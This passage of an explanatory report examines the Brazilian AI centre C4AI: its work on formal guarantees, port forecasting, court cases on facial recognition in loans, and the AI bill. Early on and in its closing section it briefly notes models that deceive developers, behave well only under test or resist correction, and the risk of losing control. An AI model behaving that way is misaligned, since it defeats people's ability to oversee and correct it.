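A guarantee, in their sense, is an assurance that a model meets a stated requirement. One of their examples is that a system should never change its answer when someone asks the same question in another language. They allow for guarantees "perhaps of statistical nature". A logical guarantee would rule out any violation, while a statistical one might allow violations in fewer than one case in a thousand. The statistical kind is easier to obtain, but it may fail when the model's inputs differ from those in the tests. They don't settle which kind is needed, and they treat finding the right formal language for requirements as part of the challenge.

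Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, has many of the same goals, including control, verification, monitoring and an understanding of models' inner workings. But Cozman and colleagues treat failures mainly as malfunctions. They don't discuss models that deceive their developers, behave well only during tests or resist correction. They also say little about how to choose the right requirements, beyond the need to express them precisely, and they expect ethical rules to follow once behaviour can be guaranteed. A model could therefore meet every formal requirement and still do harm that nobody had thought to rule out.

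### Forecasting the sea at Santos

In C4AI's ocean research, the explicit knowledge comes from physics. Ships entering the Port of Santos, the largest in Latin America, depend on forecasts of water level and currents. The Santos Operational Forecasting System (SOFS) predicts both up to three days ahead by solving simplified equations of fluid motion. These simplifications and missing information about river flow cause errors in the forecasts.

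Moreno, Netto and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Oceanic Variables Forecast in the Santos Channel by Estimating Model Error*, kept SOFS and added random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, to predict its errors. The forests were trained on past forecasts, weather readings and the differences between SOFS's predictions and sensor measurements. The system then subtracts the predicted error from each new forecast. In one training example, SOFS predicted a current of 0.35 metres per second, which was 0.03 too low. A forest that predicted this error exactly would correct the forecast to 0.38.

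The correction reduced the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, by an average of 11.9% on data kept back for testing. Bias, the tendency to err in one direction, fell by 38.7%. The root-mean-square error fell in 13 of the 14 combinations of station and variable, but for current direction it was still above 60 degrees at every station, so those forecasts remained poor.

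Researchers can also add physics during training, through equations that the network's predictions should satisfy. *A Physics-Informed Neural Network to Model Port Channels* (2022) applied such a network to an artificial rectangular channel about the size of the channel at Santos.

The best-known figure for this research is a 20% gain in accuracy. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence improves shipping forecasts in port areas* (2023) reported this gain and described tests at the ports of Santos and Paranaguá. The article compares C4AI's algorithms only with "conventional methods" and doesn't cite a paper or specify how accuracy was measured, so the source of the figure is uncertain.

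None of the centre's three 2022 papers on Santos is a clear match, though all use SOFS as the baseline. The 11.9% reduction is too small. In *Enhancing the Forecast of Ocean Physical Variables through Physics Informed Machine Learning*, Moreno, Schiaveto Neto and colleagues (2022) reported a 0.332 increase in skill, based on mean absolute error, for currents at the channel entrance. They split the training and test data at random, which probably made the test easier, since neighbouring hours could be divided between the two sets.

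The closest candidate is *Modeling Oceanic Variables with Dynamic Graph Neural Networks* (Netto, de Barros and colleagues, 2022). Its model beat SOFS by 27% on current speed and 14% on direction, an average of about 20%, on the index of agreement, which compares how closely forecasts and measurements vary together. But this model learned from sensor data without using SOFS, while the article credits a merger of physics and AI. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the measure. One version of the model improved speed forecasts by 21% on the index of agreement but reduced the root-mean-square error by only 11%.

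These results raise some doubt about C4AI's premise. At the same station, Netto and colleagues reduced the error in current speed from 0.178 to 0.158 metres per second without SOFS, and Moreno, Netto and colleagues reduced it to 0.159 from the same starting point with SOFS. The two studies used different inputs and periods, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they show no clear benefit from the physical model.

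The better argument for physics concerns rare events, since a model can't have learned about an event that hasn't happened yet, as C4AI researcher Marlon Mathias told Agência FAPESP. Storm tides are a good test, and C4AI researchers have developed a model for them that refines physical forecasts with sensor data and can handle sensor failures. *Model combines physical parameters and machine learning to predict storm tides* (Arantes, 2024) describes the method but gives no accuracy figures. The work on currents has continued, most recently in *Improving current forecast by leveraging measured data and numerical models via LiESNs* (Moreno, Barros and colleagues, 2025).

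### Health and food security

C4AI has smaller groups in health and food production. In its profile of the centre, FAPESP highlights a model that predicts depression and anxiety from social media and a tool that identifies parts of cities at risk of food insecurity. The model's results are preliminary. *A inteligência artificial na pesquisa agrícola* (Saraiva, Osório and colleagues, 2024) describes an open scheme for labelling agricultural data, which C4AI researchers are developing with Embrapa, Brazil's agricultural research corporation.

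### Stronger models and proof checkers

Language models have improved greatly since KEML's main studies. Cozman and colleagues described them as "relatively weak when faced with long reasoning chains", which is no longer true of the best ones. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures open for decades. This progress suggests that the poor transfer in the 2023 logic study reflected limits of the models or training of the time, not of learning in general.

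Researchers still disagree about which designs suit logical reasoning. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) argues informally for encoders because each of their layers can combine evidence from the whole input. Decoder-only models can partly compensate by writing out intermediate steps, but this takes repeated calls to the model and is hard to control. The argument may hold for small classification tasks, but it is hard to extend to reasoning in general, because text-generating models have since achieved a lot in mathematics and RoBERTa-large, an encoder, transferred its training poorly.

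Proof checkers provide better support for C4AI's premise. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A language model can use what it has learned to search for a proof while the checker uses explicit logic to test it, much as the addition rule tested the reading of the clinic's form. The model may make many mistakes, but the checker will reject any proof that contains one.

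This guarantee covers only what someone has stated formally. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Mathematics suits this method because its claims can be made exact. A formal requirement for a good answer about ocean biodiversity, or for safe medical advice, is much harder to write, and a checker can't test an answer without one.

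## What has C4AI contributed to AI ethics and governance in Brazil?

Legislators, regulators and judges help choose the formal requirements for AI systems that affect the public, and those requirements are useful only if they are the right ones. C4AI's humanities and social science group studies these questions. Its most substantial work is on how Brazilian courts handle disputes involving AI. The group's effect on legislation is much harder to trace.

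### AI Humanity and the comparison with the UK

Cozman's original proposal included "a small group of researchers from the humanities" to study the social impact of AI. This became AI Humanity, which the sociologist Glauco Arbix led with the political scientist João Paulo Veiga. It focused on work and public policy in emerging countries. C4AI's undated member list, *AI Humanity*, includes sixteen people, some of them researchers from USP's schools of law, communications and engineering. One of the projects linked to the centre's grant is a master's study of how drivers and delivery workers see algorithmic management, in which software assigns and evaluates work.

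Arbix, Cozman, Marcelo Finger and three other C4AI researchers also worked with CEBRAP, a social science institute in São Paulo, on the report *A inteligência artificial no Brasil e no Reino Unido* ("Artificial intelligence in Brazil and the United Kingdom"). The British embassy sponsored it in partnership with Brazil's foreign ministry. The researchers drew on publication databases, international rankings, policy documents and interviews, with most of the data from early 2021.

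| | Brazil | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2016–2020 (Scopus) | 2,683 | 8,954 |
| AI papers on health, 2016 (OECD) | 97 | 403 |
| AI papers on health, 2020 (OECD) | 164 | 678 |
| AI papers on agriculture, 2016 (OECD) | 600 | 368 |
| AI papers on agriculture, 2020 (OECD) | 750 | 515 |

Brazil published more than the UK on agriculture and much less on health. Its output on health grew by 69% in four years, but the UK's grew by 68%, so Brazil barely narrowed the gap. The UK's output on agriculture grew faster than Brazil's, by 40% against 25%. The number of papers with authors from both countries rose from 212 to 401.

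The two databases count different things. At 600 or more papers a year, Brazil's agricultural papers alone would exceed the Scopus total for all fields over the five years. The figures can be used to compare the countries within one database, but not to calculate either country's total output.

The main conclusion was that AI offered new opportunities for British and Brazilian companies, universities and governments to work together. The sponsors wanted to explore such opportunities, and the tone is often promotional. The researchers called C4AI a pioneering initiative and a national reference for other centres. They acknowledged Brazil's weak education system and deep inequality, but gave ethics and regulation only a few paragraphs.

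### The national observatory

OBIA@C4AI succeeded AI Humanity. Veiga leads it with Cristina Godoy de Oliveira, a law professor at USP's Ribeirão Preto campus and an earlier member of AI Humanity. The group studies AI's effects in Brazil and aims to extend the work to other emerging countries. Its interests include disinformation, regulation and ethical behaviour. The grant record still lists Arbix as a principal researcher.

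The group takes its name from the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory (OBIA), a body that collects information on how Brazil uses AI. The federal science ministry created OBIA, and NIC.br, the executive arm of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, coordinates it. C4AI joined as an academic branch in June 2022. In May 2023 the ministry's slides on OBIA listed three other partners: a federal centre for strategic studies (CGEE), São Paulo state's statistics foundation (SEADE) and NIC.br. The observatory then had only a pilot website.

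OBIA publishes indicators of AI use in business, government, health, education and other sectors, mostly from surveys. It also collects policy documents from around the world and aims to help Brazil's AI centres exchange information. Its first publication, in July 2024, was a book on AI in healthcare. NIC.br's *2nd Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory Seminar* (2025) set out the programme for OBIA's second annual seminar, on work, education, sustainable development and the effect of AI agents on the web.

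Brazil's 2021 AI strategy included the aim of creating an AI observatory. The 2024 Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan placed the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory (OBIA) under Axis 5, which covers support for regulation and governance. OBIA's role is to give policymakers evidence, and it doesn't make or enforce rules.

C4AI is responsible for qualitative research on two of OBIA's themes, "Legislation, Regulation, and Ethical Use" and "AI Governance". Silva, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *On the Brazilian Observatory for Artificial Intelligence*, divided the work by branch of government:

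- **Executive.** A program searches the federal transparency portal every month for AI systems that public bodies are buying.
- **Judiciary.** Another program collects decisions that mention AI from São Paulo's state appeal court.
- **Legislature.** The researchers follow the national AI bill, take part in public hearings and write technical notes for legislators. They hoped to cover state and city laws later.

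Two years after C4AI joined OBIA, its best-documented contribution was a collection of court decisions. The reported results covered only the judiciary, and much of C4AI's contribution was described as still to come.

To build the collection, the researchers drew up 103 search terms in Portuguese and English, using an OECD list and an international standard. They left out words such as "transparency", which also appears in disputes over access to public records, because these would bring up too many irrelevant cases. By 28 June 2024 the search had found 13,064 decisions, though 58 of the terms returned no results.

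That total greatly overstates the number of disputes about AI, because it includes any decision that contains one of the terms, even when the term has another meaning. "Learning agent", for example, appeared in a psychological or social sense. The researchers read 597 decisions, including 417 from the search for "facial biometrics" and 167 from "artificial intelligence" in either language. They were also developing a language-processing tool to help sort the rest.

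### Facial recognition in loan disputes

The facial biometrics cases were often about payroll loans, which the lender recovers directly from the borrower's wages or pension. A customer says they never agreed to a loan, and the bank produces a selfie that its software matched to the customer's identity photo. The court has to decide whether the match proves consent.

Oliveira, Arbix and four colleagues presented a study of these disputes at a Brazilian conference in 2023. Oliveira, Albuquerque and colleagues published a journal version, *An analysis of facial recognition in banking disputes through data scraping*, in 2026. The figures below are from the 2023 version.

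The team searched the São Paulo court's decisions for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning" in Portuguese and English. By April 2023 the search had found 190 decisions, 41 of them about payroll loans that used facial recognition. The court upheld the loan in 40 of those 41 decisions.

Judges often noted that the customer hadn't challenged the photo or the withdrawal record and hadn't asked for an expert examination. They also accepted supporting evidence such as the phone's location and IP address. According to the study, all the decisions relied on an earlier judgment, in which the court reasoned that fooling artificial intelligence with a false face takes more sophisticated fraud than forging a signature. The customer therefore had to prove the fraud. Brazilian consumer law can instead place the burden of proof on the company when the customer is the weaker party.

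The researchers thought the judges trusted facial recognition too much. It estimates how likely it is that two images show the same person, and its accuracy depends on the photo, the system and sometimes the person's ethnicity, sex or age. Brazil had no public tests of the systems its banks use. Even a correct match shows whose face was in front of the camera but not what that person agreed to.

Spending the money doesn't prove consent either. In one common fraud, a loan agent deposits an unrequested loan in a pensioner's account to earn a commission of up to 6%, and the pensioner may spend the money without knowing where it came from. The researchers recommended that Brazil's central bank set standards for facial recognition in lending, and that the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, set rules for evidence in AI cases.

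The study is good evidence of how these judges reasoned, but it can't show how many of the 40 rulings were wrong, because some customers may really have taken out the loans and the team had no independent way to check. The 41 decisions also share a precedent, so they are not 41 separate assessments of the technology.

The search may have skewed the result. The passage that favoured the banks contains the words "artificial intelligence", so searching for those words would find decisions that quoted it but could miss a ruling for a customer in which the judge wrote only of "facial biometrics". The later OBIA search included that term, which makes it a better test. Silva and colleagues found, without giving a percentage, that most of those decisions also upheld the loans, but that similar cases sometimes ended differently depending on the judge.

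A survey by the law firm TozziniFreire seems to show the opposite, but it covers all of Brazil and many kinds of AI failure, so customers could do well overall and still lose most payroll loan cases in São Paulo. *Brazilians are winning court claims for AI failures, including on facial recognition*, published by Biometric Update, reports that the firm found 140 decisions on compensation claims in which AI was the direct cause of the dispute. Courts upheld 64% of the claims on appeal.

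### The AI bill

Bill 2338/2023 (PL 2338) would create a general legal framework for AI in Brazil. It sorts AI systems by risk, based on their effects on people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets rules for each level. A commission of jurists that the Senate appointed in 2022 wrote the first draft, and the Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). In December 2025 the president sent Congress a separate bill to set up the governance system in PL 2338, which the national data protection agency would lead, according to IAB Nacional's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026). *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the president of the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, was waiting for an agreement with the Senate. By July the vote had been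 postponed until after that year's elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). A limited search found no vote by early December 2026.

### What C4AI researchers have argued

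Oliveira and her co-authors make the clearest arguments about regulation. They hold that a general AI law is only part of regulation, because judges also set rules when they decide what counts as proof or who has to provide it. A law requiring banks to use reliable systems would help customers little if courts assumed that every system was reliable. So besides calling for clearer law, they addressed their recommendations to the central bank and the National Council of Justice.

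Cozman's views are harder to establish because the limited search found no statement by him for or against PL 2338. The "Big Challenge" paper, which he co-wrote, calls for tools that could make language models follow Brazilian law, but this is a technical aim and doesn't settle what the law should require. The embassy report, which he also co-wrote, notes that companies in a government consultation often wanted separate rules for each sector and thought existing law was sufficient, but it doesn't endorse this view.

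These are the views of individual researchers and their co-authors. C4AI doesn't appear to have published a position of its own on the bill.

### Did they influence the bill?

Silva and colleagues said that the group took part in hearings and wrote technical notes, but they didn't identify any of the hearings or any passage of the bill that changed as a result. Finding such a change would require comparing the dated notes with successive versions of the bill. Even a match would be weak evidence of the group's influence if other groups had asked for the same thing.

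The one personal link is Juliano Maranhão, a USP law professor whom FAPESP lists as an associated researcher on C4AI's grant. He was a member of the Senate's commission of jurists and so worked directly on the first draft. But the commission had many members, and his membership doesn't show that C4AI shaped the text or that he spoke for the centre.

C4AI's indirect influence may be greater. Legislators and officials could use OBIA's data without citing C4AI, and a judge could become more cautious about facial recognition after reading the court study, but no evidence has been found that either has happened.

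### Governance work that belongs to CIAAM

CIAAM, which Cozman also directs, held a seminar on AI governance with its partners in São Paulo in August 2025. In April 2026 they published a document from the seminar, first as a "Charter" and later as "Takeaways". The change matters for citation because a charter suggests principles that the participants adopted, while takeaways may only record points from a discussion. The document is not a C4AI position, and the seminar was separate from OBIA's, which NIC.br scheduled for the same city and month.

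The Responsible AI chair at USP's Institute of Advanced Studies is also an initiative of CIAAM and its partners. OBIA lists C4AI and CIAAM as separate partners, but the two centres share credit for some of the work because Silva, Oliveira and Veiga gave both as their affiliation in the 2024 paper.

### Independence from IBM

IBM sells AI systems, so a Brazilian AI law would affect its business. It also co-funds C4AI, helps define the center's themes and supplies its deputy director. IBM could in theory press the humanities group to reach conclusions that suit the company. It is probably more likely that researchers would avoid subjects that might annoy a funder, and this would be very hard to detect from their publications.

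C4AI has some general protections against this. USP pays its professors, so they don't depend on IBM for their salaries. FAPESP committed as much money as IBM, and NIC.br, not IBM, coordinates OBIA. The court researchers disclosed IBM's support in their paper and put their data-collection code online, so others can check that part of the work. But the limited search found no published rule that keeps IBM out of decisions about policy research, such as which topics to fund or who sees a draft before publication.

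The published work provides little evidence of whether IBM's funding influenced the research. The court study criticised commercial uses of AI and asked for stricter rules, which suggests independence, but its targets were banks and judges, so the researchers didn't have to criticise their own funder. The embassy report repeats the companies' case for light regulation without examining it and names IBM among the global firms investing in Brazil. A report meant to promote trade and research cooperation would probably have done the same without IBM's money, so this is weak evidence of deference to industry.

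The technical notes on PL 2338 would be a better test, because the bill's rules could apply directly to companies like IBM. Readers could compare the notes with what IBM asked of Congress, particularly on the duties and liability of AI developers. Agreement wouldn't prove that IBM influenced the notes, but disagreement on an important point would be good evidence of independence.

### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

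None of the governance work found addresses catastrophic risk from AI or loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. OBIA's themes include public security, but as an area where the government uses AI, alongside education and industry. The "Big Challenge" paper comes closest, but it is mainly about malfunctions.

The group's work is relevant to AI safety in a narrower sense, because it concerns accountability for systems already in use. The loan cases show that a system's reputation for reliability can determine who has to prove that it failed. It is hard for a pensioner to prove this, because the bank holds the records and chose the software.
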